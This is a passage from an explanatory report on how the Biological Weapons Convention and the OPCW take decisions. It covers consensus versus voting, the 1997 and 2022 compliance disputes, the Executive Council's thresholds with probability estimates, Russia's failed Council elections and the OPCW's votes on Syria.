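Guthrie argues that the Ad Hoc Group could have continued in 2001, as several delegations wanted, if it had not needed consensus. He is right about the procedure, and the route that Sims proposed could then have led to a protocol without the United States. But its absence would have given other governments with doubts a good excuse to stay out too, and some of the 50 that welcomed Tóth's text had reservations.

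Such a protocol might still have been worth having. The states that joined would have had inspectors, declarations and a procedure for investigations, and twenty-five years of practice might have answered some of the American doubts. The consensus rule helps to explain why no protocol exists, but the United States refused to join for other reasons, and a different rule would not have changed its position.

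By contrast, the science and cooperation mechanisms do not need Russia to take part. Experts can review new research, and donors can pay for laboratory training, without the Russian government's approval. The consensus rule therefore denied the majority mechanisms it could have used. But the majority's own reluctance was also an obstacle, since 94 governments could have called a Special Conference and, if it adopted the usual rules, could have tried to put the mechanisms to a vote there. Guthrie attributes this reluctance to most states not wanting to be in the minority later, which would mean that the governments that complained about the veto in 2024 were also choosing to keep it.

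The annual meetings show how a single determined state can make the consensus requirement hard to escape. A majority could settle a question about observers if the meeting had rules that allowed voting on procedure, but Russia's objection prevents it from adopting any rules. At the December 2025 session of the Working Group, someone suggested fixing the rules for Review Conferences permanently, so that each conference would not have to adopt them again. That would prevent a state from blocking the rules at Review Conferences, but the suggestion itself needed consensus.

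A majority can vote to create a voluntary fund, but it cannot easily make unwilling governments pay into it, so donors can block the fund under any voting rule. In August 2026 the Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute to the cooperation fund if the European Union could not.

### What consensus delivered

The members have also created several lasting arrangements by consensus. The yearly forms date from the Review Conferences of 1986 and 1991. By 9 December 2025, 117 of the 189 members had sent in that year's forms, the sixth record in a row. The support unit has existed since 2006, and the 2022 conference gave it an extra post. Bencini said that the same conference broke "a 21-year-old deadlock" by putting verification back on the agenda. The members agreed to this in a year when Russia was at war with Ukraine and accusing the United States of violating the treaty.

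It is hard to say how much of this a voting body would also have achieved. A majority could have created the support unit or the Working Group. The forms are a better argument for consensus, because each government has to collect the information itself, and one that had voted against the forms would have had little reason to cooperate. Even so, 72 members had not submitted theirs for 2025, and nobody is responsible for checking the accuracy of the other 117.

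## How has the BWC dealt with accusations of cheating?

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have twice met formally to examine accusations that a member was breaking the treaty. Cuba accused the United States in 1997, and Russia accused the United States and Ukraine in 2022. Neither meeting settled whether the accusations were true. After the 2022 meeting, Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate, and its proposal got two of fifteen votes.

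### Articles V and VI, step by step

Under Article V, states parties promise to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem with the treaty's aims or application. The article does not explain how. The Review Conferences of 1986 and 1991 filled the gap with a procedure called the formal consultative meeting. The final document of the 1991 conference, published by the United Nations, sets out these steps:

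1. The state with a concern may first raise it privately with the state it suspects. This step is optional.
2. It sends a request for a meeting to the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records: Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They must inform every member immediately.
3. Within 30 days, the depositaries hold an informal meeting to settle the arrangements.
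4. The formal meeting opens within 60 days of the request. It can discuss the problem, suggest ways to clarify it, bring in technical experts or start a procedure at the UN. It takes decisions under Rule 28, so it may vote if it cannot reach consensus.

The accused state must give a "specific, timely response", but the text sets no date for the response or for the end of the meeting.

Under Article VI, a state that finds another in breach may lodge a complaint with the Security Council, with all possible evidence, and ask the Council to consider it. If the Council opens an investigation, every BWC member must cooperate. A Council resolution needs nine yes votes from the fifteen members, and on matters of substance any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The 1991 conference invited the Council to take up complaints "immediately",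 but again set no deadline. Ebo, the UN disarmament official, told the Council in October 2022 that the treaty gives no guidance on what an investigation would involve and that BWC members had never written any.

States have rarely used these procedures. According to UNODA, the UN disarmament office, the 2022 meeting was the second under Article V, and Russia's complaint that year was the first under Article VI. So the largest known violation of the treaty, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, was never raised under either article. A complaint to the Security Council would have faced a Soviet veto.

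### Cuba's crop pest, 1997

On 21 October 1996 a US State Department crop-duster flew over Cuba, with Cuban permission, on its way to an anti-drugs mission in Colombia. Cuba alleged that the plane repeatedly released a "white or greyish cloud of unknown substances", as Down To Earth's *Insect attack* (1997) reports. In December, Cuban officials found *Thrips palmi*, a tiny sap-sucking insect, on crops beneath the plane's route. By the following summer the insect had infested an estimated 9,000 hectares, according to the plant-health body EPPO's *Further details on Thrips palmi in Cuba* (1997). EPPO dates the first finding to March 1997, but that may only be when Cuba notified the UN's food agency.

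The United States replied that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner below him and marked his own position with a smoke generator. It added that planes of this type carry fuel in their pesticide tanks on long flights, so the spraying gear does not work.

Cuba disputed this explanation in an annex to a letter from its UN ambassador (Rodríguez Parrilla, 1997, *Letter dated 26 June 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Cuba*). It argued that no international aviation rule mentions smoke generators as a way to mark a plane's position. An air traffic controller was responsible for keeping the two planes apart, and the pilot had not told him about the airliner or the smoke. As for the fuel, the plane's main tanks gave it a range of about 1,300 km, and the flight to Grand Cayman was about 1,100 km. These points made the American account look odd, but they did not show that the plane carried insects.

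On 30 June 1997, Cuba asked for a formal meeting. The depositaries held an informal meeting on 31 July, and about 80 states parties met in Geneva from 25 to 27 August under a British chairman, Ian Soutar. According to Jean Pascal Zanders's reconstruction (The Trench, 2022), some governments doubted that the treaty covered insects, since it was written with germs and toxins in mind, but they agreed to listen without settling that question. Cuba and the United States apparently had only the first day to argue their case. Six vice-chairmen, from Brazil, Canada, Iran, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Russia, spent the second day working out what to do next.

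Cuba also asked for a mechanism to investigate its suspicions. The United States opposed this, saying it had already answered them, and the meeting took the request no further. When the meeting closed, Soutar told Voice of America that the flight and the infestation were both clear, but that the meeting had not established a "formal, causal link" between them. *Cuba / US Biological* (Schlein, 1997), the broadcaster's report, added that delegates saw no need for a field investigation at that stage.

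The meeting's official record, the United Nations' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997), gives two opinions without endorsing either. "A number of" states thought the meeting had not had time to resolve everything, while "a number of other" states thought holding it was enough to fulfil the duty to consult. The delegates agreed that governments could send in written observations, including those of their own experts, by 27 September, and that Soutar would report by the end of the year.

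Twelve states did so, by Zanders's count. The journalist Juan Tamayo describes the views of ten of them. He reports that eight Western countries found the charge false or unproven, while China and Vietnam could not draw "definite conclusions". On 15 December Soutar wrote to all members that "it has not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", partly because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed. He also wrote that the process had been impartial and had met the requirements of Article V.

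Neither government did much to establish the facts. Zanders points out that Cuba could have asked the UN Secretary-General to investigate, or complained to the Security Council, but did neither. It also does not seem to have challenged the United States to prove that the plane's equipment could not spread insects. The United States did not ask for a genetic analysis of the pest to find out where it had come from. Zanders thinks the meeting still managed the conflict well, because the two countries more or less agreed to disagree and dropped the matter.

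### Russia's claims about Ukrainian laboratories, 2022

For years Russia had claimed that laboratories in former Soviet countries were secretly developing biological weapons. The laboratories received American money under a programme to reduce the risk from old weapons work. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia raised the claim at three Security Council meetings, where UN disarmament officials answered that they knew of no biological weapons programme. Russia also put questions to the United States, rejected the reply as insubstantial, and on 29 June asked for a formal consultative meeting.

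The depositaries kept to the timetable. The informal meeting took place on 27 July, and the formal one opened on 26 August, two days before the deadline. The main sessions ran from 5 to 9 September under György Molnár of Hungary. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) records that the delegates met in private, without a broadcast or summary records. Governments could still publish their own papers, and they published more than 70.

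In *Biological weapon allegations*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Filippa Lentzos describes Russia's four lines of evidence. Russia cited an American patent that it thought could have military uses, and microbe collections in Ukrainian laboratories that it said had little to do with local diseases. It also cited a Turkish-made drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, and payments to Ukraine from a US defence agency. Russia presented its case on 5 September, and Ukraine and the United States answered over two days.

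Much of this material had innocent explanations. Many of the supposedly secret documents had been on public websites for years, according to Zanders, and the United States had listed the projects in its annual BWC forms. Ukrainian scientists had destroyed microbe samples after the invasion on the World Health Organization's advice, to prevent an accidental release, but Russia treated this as a sign of guilt.

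The press reported that 35 states sided with the United States and 7 with Russia. Lentzos reviewed the published statements and found that this count made Russia look less isolated than it was.

| Position taken | States |
|---|---|
| Alleged that the United States and Ukraine had violated the treaty | 1 (Russia) |
| Supported Russia's right to ask, or saw questions still to answer | 8, including China and Iran |
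| Rejected the allegations | 42, besides the United States and Ukraine |
| Supported the treaty and its procedures without judging the claim | 12 |
| Published no view | 25 |

The final report has one sentence on the result: "No consensus was reached regarding the outcome of the Formal Consultative Meeting." The delegates adopted the report itself by consensus. It includes a passage, worded almost the same as in 1997, that welcomes the efforts of all three countries to clarify their positions.

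There was no agreed verdict, so each side published its own. Price (2022), the US State Department's spokesman, announced in *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention* that the American delegation had "dispelled Russia's spurious allegations". Russia and seven other states declared in the *Joint Statement on the Results of the Consultative meeting* (Russian Foreign Ministry, 2022) that questions remained unresolved. The United States later complained that Russia had circulated a draft of such a statement on the first day of the meeting, before hearing the answers.

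### The Security Council vote of 2 November 2022

Russia lodged its Article VI complaint on 24 October, with a dossier of about 310 pages. According to Lentzos, the evidence was the same as in Geneva. Russia also used its seat on the Council to submit a draft resolution, which an ordinary BWC member could not have done. The draft would have set up a commission of all fifteen Council members to investigate and report by 30 November. The commission would have included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine.

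The Council voted on 2 November. China and Russia voted in favour; France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against; and the ten elected members abstained. The president announced that the draft had "failed to obtain the required number of votes" (UN Security Council, *Threats to international peace and security*, verbatim record, 2022).

The draft failed because it had two yes votes and needed nine, not because of a veto. It would have failed even if the three Western powers had abstained. A veto could have mattered only if at least seven of the ten elected members had voted yes. In *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (The Trench), Zanders infers from the president's wording that the Council treated the vote as procedural, in which case no veto applied. That may be right, but the shortage of yes votes is enough to explain the wording.

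The ten abstentions did not mean that those governments were undecided. Ireland said that the complaint had "no validity" and abstained anyway. Norway abstained to avoid setting a bad precedent for honest complaints in future. Mexico had no objection in principle to an Article VI investigation, but it considered the evidence insufficient and 28 days unrealistic, and argued that Russia, as a party to the war, should not sit on the commission. The United Arab Emirates first wanted broad agreement on how such investigations should start and proceed. Several members had reportedly suggested adding a precise mandate to the draft, but none was added.

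The dispute continued after the vote. Lentzos records in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation* that Russia repeated its claims at BWC meetings throughout 2023, while the United States declared the process "completed and closed".

### Would a vote or an investigation have settled anything?

Consensus left both accusations unresolved, so Cuba never got an answer and the United States was never cleared. But it also prevented a state that nearly everybody disbelieved from getting its accusation endorsed, because the accused states took part in the decision and could object.

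Russia's accusation in 2022 would also have failed under a two-thirds voting rule, since at most nine states were even sympathetic to it. The consensus rule protects an accused government most when the accuser has many supporters. In 2022 its main practical effect was to stop the majority from formally rejecting the charge, so Russia could go on saying that its questions were unanswered.

The states that rejected Russia's claims could have called for a vote. The 2022 meeting had adopted the Review Conference's rules, including Rule 28, and neither meeting's report mentions an attempt to use it. A motion to dismiss the claims would easily have won two-thirds of the votes cast, but it also needed 45 votes, a majority of the 89 states parties taking part. On Lentzos's count, 44 had publicly rejected the claims, including the United States and Ukraine, so the motion would have needed votes from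 states that had avoided taking sides. Time was also short. If someone had called for a vote after the national statements on 7 September, the 48-hour wait would have lasted until the final day.

Zanders sees the need for consensus between accuser and accused as a basic flaw in the procedure. He proposes a qualified majority, ideally with an understanding that members will accept the result. Rule 28 already provides the majority, so only the understanding would be new. Zanders concedes that such a vote would be a collective judgement by governments, not a statement of fact. Governments that had not seen the laboratories would still be voting on other governments' accounts of them.

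An investigating body would probably have helped most in the Cuban case, where the dispute was about a single event and some physical evidence. Investigators could have examined the plane and its tanks, tested whether its equipment could release live insects, and compared the pest's genes with those of populations elsewhere in the Caribbean. A close match with a neighbouring island would have suggested natural spread without proving it. The investigators would have had to start soon after the flight, but the meeting didn't open until ten months later.

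The UN Secretary-General has a mechanism for investigating the alleged use of biological weapons, and Cuba could have requested an investigation. Russia's claims fell outside the mechanism because they concerned laboratory research, not an attack. UN officials told the Security Council that they had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate such claims.

Even with a mandate, inspectors in Ukraine would have had a harder job. Because the ban depends on purpose, they would have needed laboratory records, funding details and interviews, as well as samples, to judge what the research was for. Some of the places they would have needed to see were under Russian occupation, and a UN team could not lawfully enter them without Ukraine's permission. Evidence that Russian forces had already handled would have been of doubtful value.

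Russia might well have rejected the findings anyway. In 2018 Georgia invited foreign experts to inspect a laboratory in Tbilisi that Russia had long accused of weapons work. Russia declined, arguing that such visits have no formal status under the BWC. It has also rejected the findings of OPCW investigators in Syria.

However, an investigation can be useful even if it doesn't persuade the accuser. Twelve states at the Geneva meeting supported the treaty without judging the claim, and thought a verification procedure would resolve questions like Russia's. In the Security Council, Kenya said that credible allegations needed an impartial investigation by a secretariat that all sides trusted. Ghana said that a conclusive judgement on Ukraine's programmes required "further assessment by the relevant institutions". An independent report would have given these governments better evidence than the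 statements of the countries involved.

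## How does the OPCW Executive Council vote, and how easily can a minority stop it?

A decision on a matter of substance needs yes votes from 28 of the Executive Council's 41 members, so any 14 can stop it by voting no, abstaining or staying away. No state can block a decision alone or is guaranteed a seat, and Russia has failed to win one at four elections in a row.

### The 41 seats

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention divides the Council's seats among five regions. The states in each region put forward Council members for two-year terms, and every OPCW member state has the right to serve in rotation. Some of each region's seats should go "as a rule" to the states in that region with the most significant chemical industries. The membership figures below come from The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria*, an analysis of a 2021 vote.

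| Regional group | OPCW members | Council seats | Of which for the largest chemical industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 56 | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 10 | 5 |
| Alternating between Asia and Latin America | – | 1 | – |

The Western group, which includes the United States and New Zealand, has 15% of the OPCW's members but 24% of the Council's seats. It has one seat for every three of its states, while Africa and Asia each have about one for every six.

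No region has enough seats to block a decision by itself, but most pairs of regions do. For example, the Western and Eastern European groups together have 15 seats, and Africa and Asia have at least 18. Even if every Western, Eastern European and Latin American member voted yes, a proposal would have at most 23 votes and need at least five more from Africa and Asia to pass.

### What takes 28 votes and what takes 21

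Procedural questions, such as whether to adjourn, need a simple majority of all members, which is 21 votes. Matters of substance need 28. If members disagree about whether a question is procedural or substantive, it counts as substantive unless 28 of them decide otherwise, so 21 members cannot pass a substantive decision by calling it procedural. The rule is looser at BWC Review Conferences, where a simple majority can settle which kind of question it is.

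Two kinds of decision have their own thresholds. The Council can grant extra help to a state under chemical attack with 21 votes, and a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters majority votes to stop it.

Unlike the Conference, the Council has no duty under Article VIII to seek consensus or observe a waiting period before it votes. It prefers consensus by custom, and according to OPCW's *Executive Council*, it has "generally been guided by the principle of consensus" in practice. This custom gives a small minority some influence, since the other members may weaken a text to avoid a vote. But if those members have 28 votes, they can adopt the text without the minority's agreement. According to The Trench, both the Council and the Conference have resorted to voting on Syria since 2018.

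Unlike delegations in the BWC's Working Group, a minority on the Council also has little chance of using up the available time. Under the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997), any member may propose closing a debate. Only two opponents may speak against the motion before the Council votes on it, and 21 yes votes end the debate.

Other rules help a minority that wants to block:

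- Once the Council has rejected a proposal, it cannot reconsider it for four months unless 28 members agree. A sponsor who expects to fall short does better to withdraw the text before the vote, because any member can bring a withdrawn proposal back.
- A proposal that costs money cannot go to a vote until the Director-General has reported on the cost.
- A member that owes two full years of contributions normally loses its vote. It apparently still counts towards the 41, since the threshold is two-thirds of "all its members". If three members were in this position, the 28 yes votes would have to come from the other 38, and 11 of those could block.

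Suspending or amending the Council's rules of procedure also takes 28 votes, so a smaller majority cannot overcome a blocking minority by changing the rules. The Council cannot change the two-thirds threshold, because the treaty sets it.

### The Conference counts differently

Under the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties* (2013), when consensus fails, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours to seek a compromise. If there is still none, the Conference votes under its own two-thirds rule, which excludes abstentions from the count. A valid meeting requires more than half of the members to be present, or at least 97 of 193 states.

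It is not always clear how hard delegates try for consensus before they vote. Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the opcw's Conference of States Parties*, found nothing in the meeting documents for a June 2018 vote on whether anyone had tried to reach consensus. The OPCW's press office told him only that members had followed all the rules. Negotiations on a consensus text failed before the best-known vote, in April 2021, according to Quinn and Masterson (2021) in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*.

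That vote, on measures against Syria, shows how much the method of counting matters. There were 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions. Another 14 states had registered but were out of the room or had lost their votes over unpaid contributions, and 43 had not registered. Only the 102 votes for and against counted, so the proposal needed 68 votes to pass and received 19 more than that.

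Under a rule requiring two-thirds of all 193 members, the proposal would have needed 129 votes and fallen 42 short. Even if all 34 abstaining states had voted yes, it would have had only 121. Since just 136 states took part, any eight of them could have blocked it by withholding a yes vote. This kind of threshold is workable in the Council because it is small and its members keep permanent delegations in The Hague. In the full Conference, opponents could usually rely on absences to block a proposal.

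Russia has complained that the Conference's rule is too easy to satisfy. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted a Russian official, Kalamanov, as saying that it lets a minority "impose its will on the majority" and contradicts the treaty's principle of consensus. Russia also argued that the 2018 decision, which passed by 82 votes to 24, lacked the support of 111 of the 193 members. That count is correct, and even the 87 votes of 2021 came from only 45% of the membership. But 56 of the 111 had not registered for the 2018 meeting and 27 abstained, so there is no reason to count all 111 as opponents. Under Article VIII, the Conference should seek consensus "as far as possible" but can vote if it doesn't reach it.

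### Why abstentions matter more on the Council

Governments that do not want to offend either side often abstain, which on the Council has the same effect as voting no. The Trench found that eight states that had voted no in 2018, including India and South Africa, abstained in 2021. This made the 2021 decision easier to pass at the Conference, but it would have made no difference on the Council.

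A Council member can therefore block a decision if 13 others abstain, even if none of them agrees with that member. Members normally vote by a show of hands, or by roll call if anyone requests it, so everyone can see how each member voted. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish American think tank, reports that Russia has pressed some states since 2017 to vote against American interests or abstain (FDD 2021). It concludes that this has delayed the OPCW's work without halting it.

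The 2021 proposal won 85% of the votes cast at the Conference, but the vote would have been close on the Council, almost entirely because of abstentions. Suppose that each region's Council members had split in the same proportions as the states from that region that took part in the Conference vote. The Western group would have produced 9.7 yes votes, the Latin American group 5.8, the Eastern European group 4.3, and the African and Asian groups about 3.5 each. With the alternating seat, the total is roughly 27, one fewer than the Council requires. The estimate is crude, since Council members are more active than the membership as a whole.

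### Comparing consensus and two-thirds by calculation

A simple calculation illustrates the gap between consensus and the Council's voting rule. Consensus requires that no state objects. If each of 190 states, about the size of the BWC's membership, independently has a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, the probability that none objects is 0.99^190, or 14.8%. The proposal would fail about six times in seven, even though fewer than two states object on average.

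The result depends heavily on the assumed 1% probability that each state objects. If that probability is 0.1%, consensus succeeds 83% of the time. At 0.5% it succeeds 39% of the time, and at 2% only 2% of the time. Consensus has at least an even chance only if each state's probability of objecting is below about 0.4%. Absent states cannot object, so lower attendance makes consensus more likely. With the 137 states that took part in the BWC's 2022 Review Conference, and a 1% probability that each objects, consensus succeeds 25% of the time.

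Suppose each of the Council's 41 members votes yes with probability 0.7, again independently. The probability of exactly k yes votes is C(41, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(41−k), where C(41, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of 41. Adding this up for every k from 28 to 41 gives a 66.5% chance that the proposal passes, even though an average of about 12 members do not vote yes.

The chance that the Council passes a proposal also changes quickly when each member's probability of voting yes is near 68%, the share of members needed to pass it (28 of 41). The proposal nearly always passes if that probability is well above 68% and nearly always fails if it is well below, as the second column of the table below shows.

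| Each member's chance of voting yes | Chance of reaching 28, all 41 independent | Chance of reaching 28, with 15 voting as a bloc |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4% | 29% |
| 60% | 18% | 54% |
| 70% | 67% | 69% |
| 80% | 98% | 80% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 90% |

The third column drops the calculation's weakest assumption, that states vote independently. States consult their allies, and many vote together. In both 2018 and 2021, 28 of the 29 Western states voted yes and the other abstained. The Trench credits coordination within the European Union for the steady support among Western states and, to a slightly lesser extent, in Eastern Europe. Overall, 64% of the states that took part in 2021 voted yes. If each Western state had decided independently with that probability of voting yes, the chance of at least 28 yes votes among them would have been about 1 in 24,000.

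The third column therefore assumes that 15 members, as many as the Western and Eastern European groups have together, all vote the same way, while the other 26 decide separately. If the bloc votes no, the proposal fails, because only 26 possible yes votes remain. If the bloc votes yes, the proposal needs just 13 of the other 26. The outcome then depends mostly on the bloc's vote. A proposal that each member is 80% likely to support now fails one time in five instead of one time in forty, while an unpopular proposal is much more likely to pass than before.

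A group too small to block a proposal by itself can still make it much less likely to pass. If five of the 41 members will never vote yes, the proposal needs 28 votes from the other 36. If each of those 36 has a 70% chance of voting yes, it passes 20% of the time, compared with 67% if all 41 members had that chance.

Blocs affect consensus differently. If the 190 states formed 19 groups of ten, and each group had a 1% chance of objecting together, consensus would succeed 83% of the time, because there would be only 19 independent chances of an objection. In practice, some states object far more often than others. If one state objects to half of all proposals, consensus cannot succeed more than half the time, however agreeable the other 189 are. BWC meetings have been closer to this second case, since the same few governments have made most of the objections.

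### Missing a true finding or adopting a false one

The calculations so far count every adopted proposal as a success. But a proposal to find that a state has used chemical weapons may be false, and should then fail. A high threshold protects innocent states but also makes it easier for guilty ones to avoid a finding.

Suppose that a Council member votes for such a finding with a probability of 70% if the accusation is true and 50% if it is false. The gap between the two is the effect of the evidence, and the 50% allows for members who vote for political reasons or make mistakes. For a Council of 41 independent members, three thresholds give these results:

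| Yes votes needed | True findings missed | False findings adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 21 (simple majority) | 0.4% | 50% |
| 28 (two-thirds) | 33% | 1.4% |
| 31 (three-quarters) | 73% | 0.07% |

A simple majority rule almost never blocks a true finding, but it lets through half of the false ones. A two-thirds rule blocks nearly all false findings, but also a third of the true ones. Consensus goes much further in the same direction. If each of 190 states has a 1% chance of objecting to a true finding and a 5% chance of objecting to a false one, the meeting adopts about one in 17,000 false findings but misses 85% of the true ones.

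Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, but better evidence can reduce both. If each member had an 80% chance of voting yes on a true accusation and a 40% chance on a false one, the Council would reject only 2.4% of true accusations under the two-thirds rule and uphold about 0.02% of false ones. A good investigation could therefore improve the Council's accuracy more than a different voting rule, provided members vote on what the investigators found.

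Bloc voting makes the Council less likely to reach the right result. If 15 members back a false accusation out of loyalty to the accuser, and each of the other 26 is as likely as not to vote yes, the Council has a 58% chance of adopting it. If the 15 instead vote no to protect a guilty ally, the other 26 are too few to adopt the finding, however good the evidence is.

### How Russia lost its seat

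The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have no veto at the OPCW and no permanent seats on its Executive Council. Russia held a seat from the organisation's first years until it lost the November 2023 election (The Moscow Times, *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board*, 2023).

Usually a regional group agrees on its candidates and the Conference approves them without a ballot. If the group cannot agree, all OPCW members choose among the candidates by secret ballot, and a simple majority of those voting is enough. The Eastern European group failed to agree on a list in 2025, so the whole membership voted, and Russia and Armenia lost, according to *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW*, by Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW.

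| Election | Winners of the Eastern European seats | Votes for Russia |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine | Fewest of four candidates |
| November 2024 | Czechia (128), North Macedonia (86) | 56 |
| November 2025 | Slovenia (122), Slovakia (107), Ukraine (99) | 51 |
| November 2026 | Poland (117), Estonia (111) | 46 |

Perepechko's *Russia was again not accepted into the Executive Council* gives the Russian totals for 2024, and TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat* gives those for 2025. Ukrinform's *Росія вчетверте поспіль не пройшла до Виконавчої ради Організації із заборони хімзброї* (2026) reports the 2026 figures announced by Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, who argued that a state that systematically violates the Convention cannot oversee it.

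Russia's one serious argument from the treaty is that one of the five Eastern European seats should as a rule go to the state with the region's most significant chemical industry. Russia can plausibly claim to be that state, but under Article VIII the criterion only guides the regional group when it chooses its candidates. The rules for the secret ballot do not repeat it, and a vote that ignores it is still valid. The criterion therefore helps a large state only as long as its regional group can agree on a list of candidates.

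Russia has no seat on the Council, but it can still attend open meetings, put items on the agenda and ask for a meeting about another state's compliance. It cannot vote, so it cannot be one of the 14 members needed to block a decision.

After the 2026 vote, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the ballot unfair because Russia and its supporters in effect had to vote for their own opponents (Telyashev 2026, *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*). Three candidates ran for two seats, and their totals add up to 274, which is what 137 ballots with two names each would produce. So Russia's supporters probably did name a rival as well, although the 2013 rules only forbid naming too many candidates, not too few. Those extra votes did not cause Russia's defeat. Even if all 46 of Russia's supporters had also chosen Estonia, Estonia would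 have had 65 votes without theirs. Russia was also far short of the 69 votes needed for a majority of 137.

Tarabrin also complained that more than a third of the Council's seats now belong to a group of states with common military and political interests, which he said would let them play the leading role and change the Convention's provisions to suit themselves. He presumably meant NATO and its partners. In the Council of 2024–25, 13 of the 41 members belonged to NATO. Adding Ukraine and New Zealand made 15, or 37%, so his figure is plausible. But Russia's absence explains little of it. The treaty has always given the Western and Eastern European groups 15 seats in total, so when Russia held one, other states in those groups still held 14.

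More than a third of the Council's 41 seats means at least 14, exactly the number needed to block. Passing anything takes twice as many votes, and the Council has no power to amend the Convention, so the bloc cannot do what Tarabrin accused it of without many votes from other regions. But if its members voted together, they could stop the Council from acting on any Russian accusation against Ukraine or a NATO state.

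## What has the OPCW decided by vote?

Between 2016 and 2021, OPCW members voted four times to act against Syria over chemical weapons. They ordered inspections, created a team to identify the attackers, set Syria's government a deadline and then took away Syria's voting rights. The government ignored the deadline, and Syria began cooperating fully only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024. In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus.

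The table lists these votes, a later one on Syria and three on other disputes.

| Date | Body | Proposal | Yes–no–abstain | Yes votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Council | No confidence in the Director-General | 17–5–18 | 28 | Failed |
| April 2002 | Conference | Dismiss the Director-General | 48–7–43 | 37 | Passed |
| November 2016 | Council | Condemn chemical attacks in Syria and order inspections | 28–4–9 | 28 | Passed |
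| April 2018 | Council | Joint Russian–British inquiry into the Salisbury poisoning | 6–15–17 | 28 | Failed |
| June 2018 | Conference | Have the OPCW identify the attackers in Syria | 82–24–27 | 71 | Passed |
| July 2020 | Council | Give Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons | 29–3–9 | 28 | Passed |
| April 2021 | Conference | Suspend Syria's voting rights | 87–15–34 | 68 | Passed |
| November 2023 | Conference | Recommend collective measures against Syria's weapons programme | 69–10–45 | 53 | Passed |

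### The consensus of September 2013

The Syrian case began without a vote. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria then agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and hand over its stockpile, under pressure from both Washington and Moscow, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The two powers settled the outline of a plan for destroying the weapons between themselves, and the Executive Council adopted the plan by consensus on 27 September. The UN Security Council ordered Syria to comply with it in resolution 2118. The Executive Council adopted the plan while Syria was still joining the Convention, which entered into force for it on 14 October.

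With Russian and American support, the plan led to the removal of Syria's declared chemicals by ship in 2014, and other countries had finished destroying them by January 2016. Inspectors later verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

The weakness was that Syria chose what to declare. In February 2016 the Director-General reported gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration that his staff could not resolve. Syria had named 26 locations, and the OPCW came to suspect about 100 more (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). The attacks also continued. The Trench reports more than 300 between 2014 and 2018, most of them with chlorine, which is too common in industry for any disarmament plan to remove.

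### November 2016: exactly enough votes

From April 2014 an OPCW Fact-Finding Mission investigated reported attacks. It could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon but had no mandate to say who. In August 2015 the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run jointly by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. By October 2016 the Mechanism had attributed three attacks to Syria's armed forces and one, with mustard gas, to the Islamic State group.

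The United States submitted a draft decision on these findings to the Executive Council on 5 October 2016, and Russia submitted a rival draft the next day. On 14 October the American delegation asked to suspend the session. The request was procedural, so it needed only 21 votes, and it passed by 23 to 3 with 13 abstentions, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Eighty-Third Session of the Executive Council* (2016). Spain circulated a new draft on 3 November, the United States withdrew its own, and the Council voted on the Spanish text on 11 November.

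The decision received 28 votes, the minimum needed to pass. Libya, Morocco, Saudi Arabia, Senegal and Vietnam were among those in favour. China, Iran, Russia and Sudan voted against, and nine members abstained.

The wording may have helped the decision pass. In the final text (OPCW, 2016), the Council condemned the attacks "as reported by" the Mechanism and called on every party identified to stop, which covered the Islamic State as well as the Syrian government. It also supported the "continuing cooperative efforts" between Syria and the OPCW's staff, and added that the decision set no precedent. The record doesn't show which of these phrases won a vote, but the sponsors had reason to include all of them because they had no votes to spare.

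The decision also required the Technical Secretariat to inspect the sites that the Mechanism had linked to the attacks, as soon as it was safe. The Secretariat was to inspect two research centres near Damascus, Barzah and Jamrayah, twice a year, with access to every room. The Council also put Syria's weapons programme on the agenda of all its future sessions until it decided that nothing was left of the programme.

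The Trench dates majority voting on Syria from June 2018, but the Council had already resorted to it here.

### June 2018: a way round a veto

On 4 April 2017, sarin killed around 100 people in the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun. The Joint Investigative Mechanism held Syria responsible that October, and in November Russia vetoed a further extension of the Mechanism's mandate. The Fact-Finding Mission could still confirm attacks, but the OPCW again had no way to identify who carried them out.

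France responded in January 2018 by starting a group of governments opposed to impunity for chemical attacks. These governments campaigned for a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, where Russia has one vote and no veto. On 27 June the Conference voted 82 to 24 to instruct the Technical Secretariat to identify the perpetrators itself.

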